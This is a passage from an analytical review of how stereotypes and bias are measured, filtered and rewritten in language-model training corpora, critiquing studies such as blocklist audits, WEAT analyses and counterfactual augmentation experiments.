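The positive words became more likely only because fewer sentences remained. If the program deleted no sentence containing "generosity", a rise to 112% means it removed about 11% of the sentences about Arabs. On that assumption, about 41% of the sentences with both "Arab" and "terrorist" survived. The classifier must have rated most of these as neutral or positive, which explains why the probability of "terrorist" fell less than that of "supremacist". Some of the surviving sentences may reject the stereotype. Udagawa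 and colleagues give a similar example, a sentence saying that not every white person is racist and not every Black person is a criminal. Their classifier rates it as neutral, so it stays in the corpus.

The large reductions are weak evidence that the classifier was right. The team chose words that occurred in sentences the classifier rated as negative, then deleted nearly all such sentences, so the words would have become rarer even if the classifier was wrong. It is more informative that harmless associations hardly changed, because a cruder filter that deleted every sentence containing both "white" and "racist" would also have removed the neutral example. For an independent check, people could compare samples of the text from before and after the deletion.

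The team didn't train a model on the balanced text because pretraining would have cost too much. Their results therefore concern the corpus alone.

### Embedding association tests

The older way to find implicit stereotypes is to train word embeddings on a corpus and apply the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of target words by their closeness to two sets of attribute words. To compare results, researchers usually report an effect size, the difference between the two target sets' average associations divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all target words. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. According to *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019), the test's creators concluded that corpora contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

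Embeddings can reveal associations that direct counting misses. Suppose one sentence reads "She worked nights on the ward" and another reads "The nurse worked nights on the ward". "She" and "nurse" never occur together, but they appear in similar contexts, so training moves their vectors closer. This helps in a small corpus, where a group label and a trait may seldom share a sentence. However, analysts can't simply look up the sentences that produced the result, as they can with a count.

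*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) partly overcomes this with a method that estimates how the WEAT score would change if a given document were missing from the corpus. The study also tested a count-based version that needs less computation. In *New York Times* articles, effect sizes from counts and from embeddings were correlated (r² = 0.73), but counts were worse at identifying the documents responsible. In one Wikipedia test, removing the ten documents that the count-based version rated as most biasing lowered the effect by only 4%, while the documents found by the main method had a much larger influence.

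A more serious problem is that embeddings also encode how often each word occurs. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia into random order. The shuffled text contains no stereotypes, because words occur near each other only by chance. But two common kinds of embedding still associated frequent words with men, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. One kind, GloVe, also associated rare words with women. The team suggests that these false associations arise because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the text and "she" only 3.5 million times. The PMI score did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly towards men at all frequencies.

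In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of only one word, "he". They deleted sentences containing it until about 10,000 uses remained, while "she" stayed above three million. Because they chose the sentences at random, the remaining ones covered about the same mixture of topics as before. In the resulting GloVe embeddings, however, "war" and "battle" could appear more female than "hostess", and "lioness" more male than "wrestler". They found similar distortions for "African" and "European", and for "rich" and "poor".

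This can make under-representation look like hostility. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) applied WEAT to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas to measure whether names typical of Black Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names typical of white Americans were. The scores correlated with local results on a psychological test of implicit racial bias (0.23), and the association was almost as strong (0.22) after they controlled for poverty, education and other factors. But when they also controlled for how often the Black names occurred in the tweets, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

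Their explanation is that people use negative words less often than positive ones, and embeddings tend to place rare words near one another. Where few Black people live, tweets rarely contain the names, so the names end up near unpleasant words, and the test mostly measured how rare they were. An analyst could likewise mistake rarity for bias with a religion such as Buddhism, which Small Heap rarely mentions.

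Cosine similarity is also less reliable when vectors crowd into a narrow cone, as they do in many models, than when they spread out evenly in all directions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, report that two random vectors from GPT-2, an early language model, have an average similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. They rescaled the vectors of seven models to spread them evenly and repeated ten standard tests on each. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effects grew while others shrank.

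*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) adds that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype is present but can't prove that it is absent. If the test finds no stereotype, the analyst may just have chosen the wrong words.

For most corpus work, counting co-occurrences is therefore the better first choice. Valentini and colleagues found that PMI correlated with the share of women in American occupations about as well as embeddings did (0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for two kinds of embedding). PMI also lets the analyst trace a score back to the sentences that produced it. Its main drawback is that the analyst has to list synonyms that embeddings would connect automatically.

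### Is the association a stereotype?

If a good measure of textual bias tracks how many women do each job, then accurate text would give "nurse" a high score because most nurses are women, so the score can't distinguish a stereotype from an accurate description. An analyst can defend wanting nursing to be equally associated with men and women, but has to say that the goal is to change how text portrays nursing rather than correct an error.

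For occupations, labour statistics provide a comparison: a corpus exaggerates if it links women with nursing more strongly than employment figures do. No comparable statistics can show whether a corpus links "terrorist" with "Arab" too strongly. Every report of an attack may be accurate, but news outlets report attacks and not the millions of Arabs who spent the same day at work. The share of terrorism reports that mention Arabs is also different from the share of Arabs who are terrorists, which is tiny. True sentences can therefore together give a false impression of a group, and it seems right to call that an implicit stereotype. A developer might still keep the reports, because a model trained without information about terrorist attacks would be less useful.

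Other associations in the results aren't about traits. The words that occur with "Black" and negative regard include "cops", "shot", "breathe", "misconduct" and "falsely". "Breathe" presumably comes from "I can't breathe", words spoken by Black men whom police killed. Shejole and Bhattacharyya's definition of a stereotype includes the relation between the group and the attribute, but co-occurrence provides only a group and a word. "Shot" could refer to the shooter or the victim, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* notes that methods based on group terms can't tell subjects from objects.

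One remedy is to count the attributes of people instead of the words around them. *StereoTales* (2026) does this for short stories written by language models. Three models extract 19 attributes of the main character, such as age, gender and religion, and the study tests which attributes occur together more often than chance would predict. It corrects for the large number of comparisons, some of which would otherwise seem significant by luck. Applying this method to a web corpus would take a lot of computation, but an analyst could apply it to the few hundred sentences that made each word suspicious.

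### Reports of racism

Whether a report of racism expresses negative regard depends partly on who does what in it. In the invented sentence "The landlord refused to rent the flat to a Black family", something bad happens to the family, but the writer shows no disrespect for them, so the regard towards Black people should be neutral. The word list for "Black" suggests that the classifier often labels such sentences negative. If so, the cap would delete reports of discrimination against Black people as if the reports themselves were attacks, and the figures for negative regard would be highest for groups that suffer the most reported violence.

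Reports that members of a group were racist are harder to classify. Udagawa and colleagues give the example of a man who said that three white males had attacked him and made racist comments. Their system rates the sentence as negative towards white people. There is a case for this rating, because the sentence portrays white men as violent racists, and a model that learns from thousands of similar sentences may come to associate white men with violent racism.

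However, writers seldom mention that a person is white unless race matters to the story. A report about a white dentist who wins a tennis tournament will usually just call her a dentist. The figure of more than 20% therefore describes sentences in which someone's whiteness seemed worth mentioning, many of which concern racism, and not how the corpus portrays white people in general. The difference between this figure and the one for Asian people partly reflects writers' reasons for naming each group.

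Counting only statements about a whole group would find explicit stereotypes but miss implicit ones, which arise from many reports about individuals. It seems better to keep three separate totals: sentences that disparage the group, sentences in which its members do harm, and sentences in which they suffer it. The same rule has to apply to every group, so if an assault by white men counts as negative regard, an assault by Arab men must too.

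A baseline would help with the second total. *Dialect vs Demographics* subtracts the negative regard in the matching Wikipedia text from that in a model's answer, so that the model isn't blamed for unpleasant history. For a corpus, an analyst could compare news reports with court records to see how often the reports name the attacker's group. If they name it for most Arab attackers but few white ones, the corpus is biased even if every report is true.

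## What do detection errors cost when flagged text is removed or rewritten?

Developers usually respond to a flag by deleting the text or rewriting it. Suppose a health page says "The clinic offers tests for women who have sex with women", and a filter flags the sentence because it contains "sex". If the developer deletes it, the corpus loses a harmless sentence about a group it rarely mentions, and the remaining text doesn't show that anything is missing. If a program swaps "women" for "men", the amount of text stays the same and the new sentence reads well, but it may be false, because the clinic may not test men. Neither method removes a stereotype that the detector misses.

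### Deleting a sentence or a whole page

The harm from a wrong flag depends on how much text the filter deletes because of it. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one ordinary sentence in 1,000. If it deletes only that sentence, the corpus loses 0.1% of its ordinary text. If it deletes the whole page containing the sentence, a page of 100 ordinary sentences has about a 10% chance of being deleted, and longer pages are deleted more often than short ones.

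Görge and colleagues' stereotype filter deletes individual sentences. In Small Heap, it removed 2.6% of the sentences that mention gender, 3.4% of those that mention age and 7.8% of those that mention religion, which had the least text to begin with. People may write more stereotypes about religions, but the detector also produces many false positives, so some of the deleted sentences about religion were probably ordinary text about believers.

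The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

Among the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues searched for, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on pages that the blocklist dropped. The researchers read a small sample of these pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including several that discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of these deletions were intended, but the blocklist also removed ordinary text about gay people.

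The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages that a classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English. However, the classifier was trained on tweets, and some of the removed pages may be misclassified lists of search terms, like those that Deas and colleagues found in C4. Such lists may well contain pornographic words. The blocklist accounts for only part of the scarcity of African American English in the corpus. By Dodge and colleagues' figures, the dialect would have made up about 0.11% of the corpus without the blocklist, instead of 0.07%.

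### Which groups do the filters flag?

Stranisci and colleagues' 2026 audit covered four pretraining filters: C4's blocklist; Hatebase, a list of slurs; the toxicity classifier used for Dolma; and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. It also covered three moderation models, which developers normally use to check a finished chatbot's prompts and answers. The table gives the share of sentences that the blocklist and each moderation model flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

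| Group mentioned | C4's blocklist | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and moderation models flag mentions of marginalised groups too often. Their figures support this for the moderation models and the blocklist, but not for the other filters. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier both flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7% for Hatebase, 20.5% against 23.0% for Dolma's classifier), and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The blocklist consists mainly of sexual vocabulary, and its decisions matched those of the moderation models more closely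 than the other filters' did. Much of the over-flagging may therefore come from how often sexual words appear near each group's labels.

That may also explain the figures for Central Americans. Since 99.3% of the sentences contain a word from a list of sexual terms, many probably come from pornography or escort sites, perhaps from copies of a few pages. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences. Counting each website once would show whether the filters treat Central Americans differently or the sample contains many pages of one kind.

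The rates in the table are so high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Such rates can't show how often a filter removes text about a group. Suppose the filters together flag 1% of all sentences about one group and 10% of those about another, and the blocklist flags 77% of those flagged sentences for the first group and 48% for the second. The table would show a higher rate for the first group, but the blocklist would remove only 0.77% of all sentences about that group, compared with 4.8% for the second.

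The published figures don't quite fit this description either. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%, so some unflagged sentences must have been included. Without them, the blocklist's rate for cisgender mentions would be at least 63%, much closer to the 76.8% for transgender mentions.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), an earlier study by two members of the same team, measured overall removal rates, without first selecting flagged sentences. It took five samples of about 100,000 Common Crawl documents each and looked up the people named in them on Wikidata. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6%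 of mentions of men.

The blocklist removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, but women's share of mentions barely changed, falling from 21.5% to 21.2%. Quality filters keep pages that resemble a chosen set of good ones. One that favoured the kind of page Reddit users recommend had a far larger effect in the opposite direction. It removed about 44% of mentions of men and 33% of mentions of women, which raised women's share to 24.7%.

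The average also doesn't show whose mentions are removed. For Western women, the occupation with the most flagged mentions was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common occupations in the full sample. A developer may well want to remove that text. Other matches were plainly wrong. The most frequent match for C4's blocklist was "dick", and since every sentence in the test named a well-known person, many of the matches presumably referred to men called Dick. One of the five most frequent matches for Hatebase was "married to", so sentences that say whom someone is married to are flagged as hate speech.

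### Would people have deleted the same text?

For the 2026 audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the moderation models had flagged. One sentence they wanted to keep, which Dolma's classifier had flagged as toxic, explains how doctors scrape a wart to see the blood clots inside it.

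The 88.5% isn't the filters' false-alarm rate, partly because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and moderation models disagreed. Flags on these sentences are likely to be more doubtful than the average flag. The students also weighed two harms rather than judging whether a sentence was toxic. They kept 54 sentences because removing them would silence a political viewpoint. One was a hostile claim about immigrants and the Democratic Party that all three moderation models had flagged. A filter that removes such a sentence may have detected what its developers wanted it to.

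The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but much of that agreement could be chance because they kept most sentences. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. If both rejected sentences at the same rate, these figures imply that each removed about one in six, and that they agreed on fewer than four in ten of the sentences that at least one of them wanted to remove. Advertisements for sex work were especially hard to judge. Among the reasons given, 41 were for removing such text because it treats sex workers as commodities, and 22 were for keeping it because removal would make them invisible.

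The audit is good evidence that these filters delete a lot of text a careful reader would keep, but weak evidence for any exact percentage. Having more people, including members of the groups concerned, read a random sample of flagged sentences would give a better estimate.

### Filters that don't look for harm

Filters can also remove text by or about a group because it scores as badly written or not English enough. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator. They extracted the creator's interests, occupation and location from that page, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. For most filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages.

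A classifier that scores text higher when it resembles Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, more than three times the average rate. It favoured pages by foreign correspondents and game developers. In general, the quality classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. Lucy and colleagues attribute much of this to subject matter, since a classifier trained with news sites and Wikipedia as examples of good text will favour the topics they cover.

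Lucy and colleagues found that one language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. The difference remained when they controlled for topic and length. Some of the removed pages were in English but full of local names or product names, and others included a translation.

Lucy and colleagues didn't measure race or gender, because few people state either on such pages, so the study can't be compared directly with the audits of harm filters. But it shows that a developer who checks only the harm filter will miss much of what happens to a group's text. They also point out that exclusion isn't always a loss for the people excluded, since some website owners don't want a company to train on their work.

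### Rewriting with counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) swaps group labels in sentences to even out how often each label appears. Two-sided CDA keeps the original sentence and adds the changed one, so the corpus grows. One-sided CDA, which Görge and colleagues use, replaces the original. The program finds sentences to rewrite by matching them against a word list, so a false match can introduce an error, such as changing "king penguin" to "queen penguin".

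Their plain version works as follows:

1. It selects sentences that mention the largest group, such as men.
2. It gives each one a 50% chance of being rewritten.
3. It replaces the group's labels with randomly chosen labels for a smaller group. For gender, it uses each word's part of speech to choose between forms such as "his" and "him".

The grammar-aware version is more cautious. It skips any sentence that contains a year or a word from a list of political and historical terms, such as "election" or "war", because a swap there could falsify history. It also calculates how many sentences must change to reach an equal split, instead of leaving this to chance. A language model picks the new word in 80% of cases, and the program picks at random in the rest. Finally, a language model checks whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually correct, and the program keeps the original if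 the new sentence fails either check.

One person then judged 100 sentences from each attribute. The last column of the table gives the share of decisions this person considered correct.

| Attribute | Method | Sentences rewritten | Fall in DR score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain | 189,667 | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | Grammar-aware | 80,279 | 63% | 77% |
| Age | Plain | 18,056 | 85% | 23% |
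| Age | Grammar-aware | 1,306 | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,124 | 47% | 6% |
| Religion | Grammar-aware | 1,216 | 7% | 46% |

For gender, the grammar-aware version is better on both measures. For age and religion, the developer has to choose between a version that lowers the DR score a lot but produces mostly faulty sentences and one that produces fewer faults but lowers the score very little. Even the cautious version's decisions for religion were wrong more than half the time, although Görge and colleagues write that its correctness exceeds 70%.

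The last column may also overstate how well the grammar-aware version rewrites, because it counts a justified refusal to swap as correct. For age, the program rewrote only about 2% of the relevant sentences, so most of its 78% could come from leaving sentences alone. Leaving a sentence alone is right when it can't be changed safely, but it is little evidence of the quality of the 1,306 new sentences. A separate score for rewritten sentences would measure that quality.

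The 44% fall in the DR score for gender under the plain method also needs correcting, because the method turned a male surplus into a female one. An equal split in Small Heap required changing 178,391 male labels to female. The plain method rewrote 189,667 sentences and changed at least one male label in each, so it must have changed too many. The resulting DR score of 0.121 corresponds to about 62% female labels, but because the score has no sign, it can be mistaken for a smaller male surplus.

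### Why pronouns are easier to swap than religions

English speakers have to choose "he" or "she" whenever they use a singular pronoun for someone whose gender they know, even when gender is irrelevant to the subject. In an example from Görge and colleagues, an engineer says she will review the code, and the sentence makes just as much sense with "he". Writers seldom mention someone's religion or age unless it is relevant, so the rest of the sentence usually depends on that detail.

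One real sentence in Small Heap reports that people supported a teacher after a Catholic school in Clintonville dismissed her for naming her female partner in an obituary. The plain method replaced "Catholic" with "muni", a word from the Hindu list. The grammar-aware method replaced it with "Hindu", producing a grammatical sentence that falsely blames Hindus for the dismissal. The final check can't reliably catch this error, because nothing in the sentence shows that the school isn't Hindu.

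Errors like this matter most for the smallest groups. The grammar-aware method divides the surplus of Christian mentions equally among the other four religions, so each gets roughly 300 of the 1,216 rewritten sentences. Small Heap has only 377 mentions of Buddhists, so after rewriting, more than two fifths of its Buddhist mentions would be in sentences originally about Christians. A model would learn little about Buddhism from those sentences, even though they would make the number of mentions more balanced across religions.

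Some mistakes may come from the instructions. One worked example in the prompt for choosing a word turns a Buddhist monk into a Jewish one, although Judaism has no monks. Another changes "The Christians gathered" to "Buddhist gathered", which is ungrammatical. Better examples and a newer model would probably reduce such errors, but they wouldn't help where the model hasn't learned the facts about a particular school or person.

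Changing a pronoun can also make a sentence about a real person false. In a news sentence from Small Heap about a billionaire investor with a plan to split California into six states, both methods changed "he" to "she". The grammar-aware version didn't skip the sentence because its list of political words includes "election" and "vote" but not "ballot", the word used here. News and encyclopedia articles contain many facts that such changes can make wrong, unlike an invented example about an engineer.

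Because the program treats each sentence separately, it can also change a person's gender partway through an article. If ten sentences refer to the same man and each has an even chance of a swap, the chance that his gender stays consistent is about 1 in 500. The validator judged single sentences, so the table doesn't include this error. Using coreference resolution to swap all references to a person together would fix the inconsistency, though the article could still be false.

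### Filtering, or keeping the text with a label

The best argument for filtering despite the errors is that developers have far more web text than they need from most groups, so a harmless sentence is usually easy to replace. Deleting a sentence also can't introduce a falsehood, as rewriting it can. And much of the removed text is pornography, spam and other material that few people would miss.

There is some evidence that removing toxic text reduces bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) pretrained small language models on a corpus of about 100 million words and found that deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences helped little. The experiment filtered for toxicity, so the result may not carry over to filtering for stereotypes, most of which aren't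 abusive.

Developers can instead keep the text and record the flag beside it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports, the developers of Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a public collection of web text that marks adult pages using a blocklist of about 3.7 million web addresses. Developers who download such a corpus can keep or drop the marked pages.

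The main advantage of labeling text instead of deleting it is that mistakes are easier to correct. If a filter flags the name Dick as an obscenity, a developer can remove those labels, but restoring deleted text means going back to the original crawl. Labels also let outsiders compare flag rates between groups, which is impossible if the developer publishes only the text left after filtering. A labeled corpus can also serve several purposes, since a team building a hate-speech detector needs sentences that a team building a children's tutor would leave out.

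Results from trained models partly support this side. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a study in which filtering toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering harmful text didn't consistently make models harder to misuse, although filtering out knowledge relevant to biological weapons did work. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that methods for making a model's output less toxic also made the model worse at handling African American English and mentions of minorities. They tested changes to models rather than to training text, so their result is only indirect evidence about filters.

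Labelling also has drawbacks. It postpones the decision about what to do with flagged text, and if the developer eventually drops every labelled sentence, the result is the same as deletion. If the developer instead trains the model to avoid text like the labelled sentences, the model may learn from wrong labels to avoid ordinary mentions of a group. None of these studies compares deleting, rewriting and labelling the flagged text in the same corpus, so the main argument for labels is that mistakes can be undone.

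The choice can vary with the text. For a large group in a web corpus, deletion is probably acceptable if a sample shows that most flags are right. For a small group, each wrong deletion removes more of what a model could learn, and checking the flags is more feasible. Görge and colleagues' filter deleted 1,705 sentences that mention religion from Small Heap. One person could have read them all in less than ten hours, at 20 seconds each.

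## Does less bias in the data mean less bias in the model?

A developer who finds 2.5 male labels for every female one in the training text and evens them out usually hopes the model will treat women and men more equally. This hope depends on three assumptions: that the count reflects a real skew in the text, that training passes the skew on to the model, and that a bias test can detect the change.

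The count is most reliable for gender and less reliable for age and stereotypes, where many of the matches or flags may be wrong. Most experiments on the rest of the chain are also about gender.

### Fine-tuning on original, neutralised and debiased text

To test whether less bias in the data means less bias in the model, Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the two debiased versions of Small Heap. They had deleted flagged stereotypes from both versions and swapped male labels for female ones, using the plain method in one version and the grammar-aware method in the other. The models were Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that a model adjusts in training. Earlier experiments of this kind mostly used older and smaller models, such as BERT and GPT-2.

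The method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A large weight matrix W in the pretrained model becomes W + BA in the tuned model. B and A are thin matrices, here with an inner dimension of 16, so they contain far fewer numbers to train than W. Training made ten passes through about 18.7 million tokens of text for each model.

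For comparison, the team also tested each model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on Small Heap Neutral, and after fine-tuning on unchanged sentences from Small Heap. The unchanged set contained only sentences that mention gender and was similar in size to the debiased sets.

HellaSwag, a test of common sense, measured general ability by asking for the most plausible continuation of a scenario. Four published tests measured bias:

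- RedditBias compares how surprising a model finds Reddit sentences about a group with how surprising it finds the same sentences about the majority group. The result is a t-value, and a negative one indicates bias against the targeted group.
- HONEST counts hurtful completions of sentences such as "X are good at".
- CrowS-Pairs gives the share of its sentence pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype.
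- BBQ asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer and measures how far the model's guesses lean towards a stereotype.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | HellaSwag (higher is better) | RedditBias (ideal 0) | HONEST (lower is better) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 0.5) | BBQ (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.600 | −4.75 | 0.147 | 0.641 | 0.112 |
| Tuned on unchanged text | 0.536 | −1.16 | 0.124 | 0.603 | 0.016 |
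| Tuned on neutralised text | 0.549 | −1.47 | 0.146 | 0.641 | 0.155 |
| Tuned on debiased text, plain swaps | 0.540 | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.631 | 0.056 |
| Tuned on debiased text, grammar-aware swaps | 0.546 | −1.55 | 0.121 | 0.625 | 0.077 |

### Why the unchanged text is the control that matters

Most of the improvement in the table must come from fine-tuning on this kind of text, rather than from debiasing it. Between the first and last rows, the RedditBias score moves from −4.75 to −1.55, and the other three bias scores improve too. But fine-tuning on the unchanged text, which keeps its stereotypes and male surplus, moves the RedditBias score even closer to zero.

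The other models show the same pattern. Across the three models and four bias tests, training on the grammar-aware text gives a better score than the pretrained model's in 9 of 12 comparisons, but a better score than training on the unchanged text in only 4. Görge and colleagues point out that many earlier studies compared their debiased model only with the pretrained one. Some of the successes those studies reported may therefore have had little to do with debiasing.

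Training on biased text may have reduced measured bias by making the model less capable. Its HellaSwag accuracy fell by more than six points, and Trhlik and colleagues found that more capable models tend to score as more biased, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 standard models. Alternatively, ten passes over news and encyclopedia articles may have changed how the model handles Reddit's style. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

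The results also don't show that debiased text is worse than unchanged text. By the usual convention, a t-value between about −2 and 2 isn't statistically significant, so none of the four tuned versions in the table shows significant bias on RedditBias. The two smaller models started at −1.42 and −1.24, so they had no detectable bias to remove. The CrowS-Pairs scores are all multiples of 1/320, so the test presumably used 320 pairs. If so, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the stereotype in 193 pairs after tuning on the unchanged text and in 200 after tuning on the grammar-aware text, a difference that chance could easily produce. Görge and colleagues list the same BBQ score, 0.1123, for both pretrained Llama models, which may be a copying error.

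### The occupation test

Görge and colleagues also wrote a simpler test. The model completes each of 20 sentence openings, such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 100 times. Ten openings name stereotypically female jobs and ten name stereotypically male jobs. The team calculated the DR score separately for each set.

For the male-stereotyped jobs, the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.29 to 0.03 after fine-tuning on the grammar-aware text. Fine-tuning on the unchanged text left the score at 0.30, which suggests that the debiasing caused the drop. For the female-stereotyped jobs, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.24 with the grammar-aware text but fell to 0.10 with the unchanged text.

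The published scores include a direction, so they can be converted into the female share of gendered completions. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for female-stereotyped jobs and the second is for male-stereotyped ones. The second column gives the approximate female share of gender labels in the tuning text, also calculated from the DR scores.

| Tuning text | Female labels in the text | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
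|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% / 36% | 73% / 25% | 71% / 21% |
| Unchanged | 28% | 85% / 29% | 72% / 19% | 60% / 20% |
| Neutralised | 35% | 86% / 46% | 66% / 22% | 55% / 23% |
| Grammar-aware swaps | 42% | 95% / 65% | 87% / 51% | 74% / 47% |
| Plain swaps | 62% | 98% / 85% | 88% / 59% | 85% / 64% |

Görge and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the direction of the swaps, since their program only replaced male labels with female ones. The rewritten text therefore contained more women engineers but no additional men who were nurses, and nothing in it countered the model's association of nurses with women. Deleting stereotypes from a small dataset didn't help either, because training on new text that lacks a stereotype doesn't by itself remove it from the model.

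This account is plausible, but the table suggests that an even simpler process is also at work. Across all three models, the more female labels the text contained, the more often the model completed male-stereotyped jobs with a woman. The models seem to have learned to write about women more often in general, which looks like progress when the job is engineer but overcorrection when it is nurse.

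The link between gender and job also weakened. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two sets of jobs was 40 percentage points after the unchanged text and 27 after the grammar-aware text. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gaps were 53 and 36 points. Qwen's gap is harder to interpret because its first figure is already 95% and can hardly rise further. Each version also comes from a single training run.

The occupation test is therefore the experiment's best evidence that training passes a skew in the data on to the model. But this evidence is about the balance of labels, not the stereotype filter. The filter's separate effect is unknown, because it removed few of the sentences that mention gender and no version of the text was filtered without the swaps.

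### Do corpus statistics predict what a model writes?

Fine-tuning adds a little text to a model that has already been trained on trillions of tokens, so studying pretraining should reveal more about the effect of the data. One way to do this with fairly few resources is to count the associations in an open corpus and check whether the model trained on it reproduces them. Thaler and colleagues describe *Cross-Care* (2024), which examined links between diseases and demographic groups, as one of the first studies of this kind, though it covered a limited corpus.

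Thaler and colleagues compared the job counts in Dolma with the outputs of the first OLMo model. They had three versions of the model write more than three million texts from prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". The base version, which had only been pretrained, closely followed the corpus. It under-represented women in most occupations, and its average distance from an equal split was 0.35, compared with 0.25 in Dolma. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the bias in its data.

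The amplification may come partly from how the researchers counted gendered words. In Dolma, they counted every gendered word near a job title, but in the model's texts, they discarded any text that contained both male and female words. If three quarters of gendered words are male and each text contains two, chosen independently, then 56% of the texts are all male and 6% are all female. Discarding the mixed texts raises the male share from 75% to 90%. Real texts mostly refer to one person throughout, so the actual distortion is probably smaller, but using the same counting rule for both sets of texts would remove the doubt.

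Yahia and colleagues looked at individual stereotypes. One test item is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", with "diligent" as the alternative to "lazy". They used pointwise mutual information to measure which word is more strongly associated with "Italy" in the corpus, and compared the result with the model's preference. They repeated this for two benchmarks and many saved copies of OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, another open model, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

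At the start of training there was no correlation. By step 2,000 it was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks, and in OLMo it stayed fairly stable through later training. The bias scores also rose early. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the increase came in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. This supports the idea that models learn stereotypes the same way they learn other word associations. However, the evidence is only correlational, and the OLMo counts come from a sample of one part of the corpus.

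The link between data and model is less clear in speech translation. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared the gender that translation models chose for particular terms with the gender those terms had in the training data. In 221 of the 243 cases where one model chose a masculine form in Spanish, that form was also the more common one in the data. But none of the models closely followed the data term by term. They seem to have learned a general preference for the masculine, so an auditor who corrected the counts for a few job titles might see little change in how the model translates them.

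### Pretraining on altered text

To find out how changing the corpus affects a model, researchers have to train a new model on the changed corpus. Trhlik and colleagues made this practical by using a small BERT-like model, which learns to fill in missing words. Pretraining it took just over 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT itself.

In one experiment, researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term. This balanced the corpus but enlarged it by 59%, so they trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Both changes slowed learning by about the same amount. The swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only a little. Repeating the run with the swapped copies from four random starting points gave similar results. A more elaborate version, in which a language model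 rewrote references to race and gender, reduced bias further and slightly improved performance.

This is stronger evidence than the fine-tuning experiment that better data can give a less biased model. However, because such small models can't handle more realistic tasks, Trhlik and colleagues measured bias only with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which are well known to contain faulty items. They recommend checking promising methods on larger models. Their swaps also went in both directions, unlike those of Görge and colleagues, so the better result may not come from pretraining alone.

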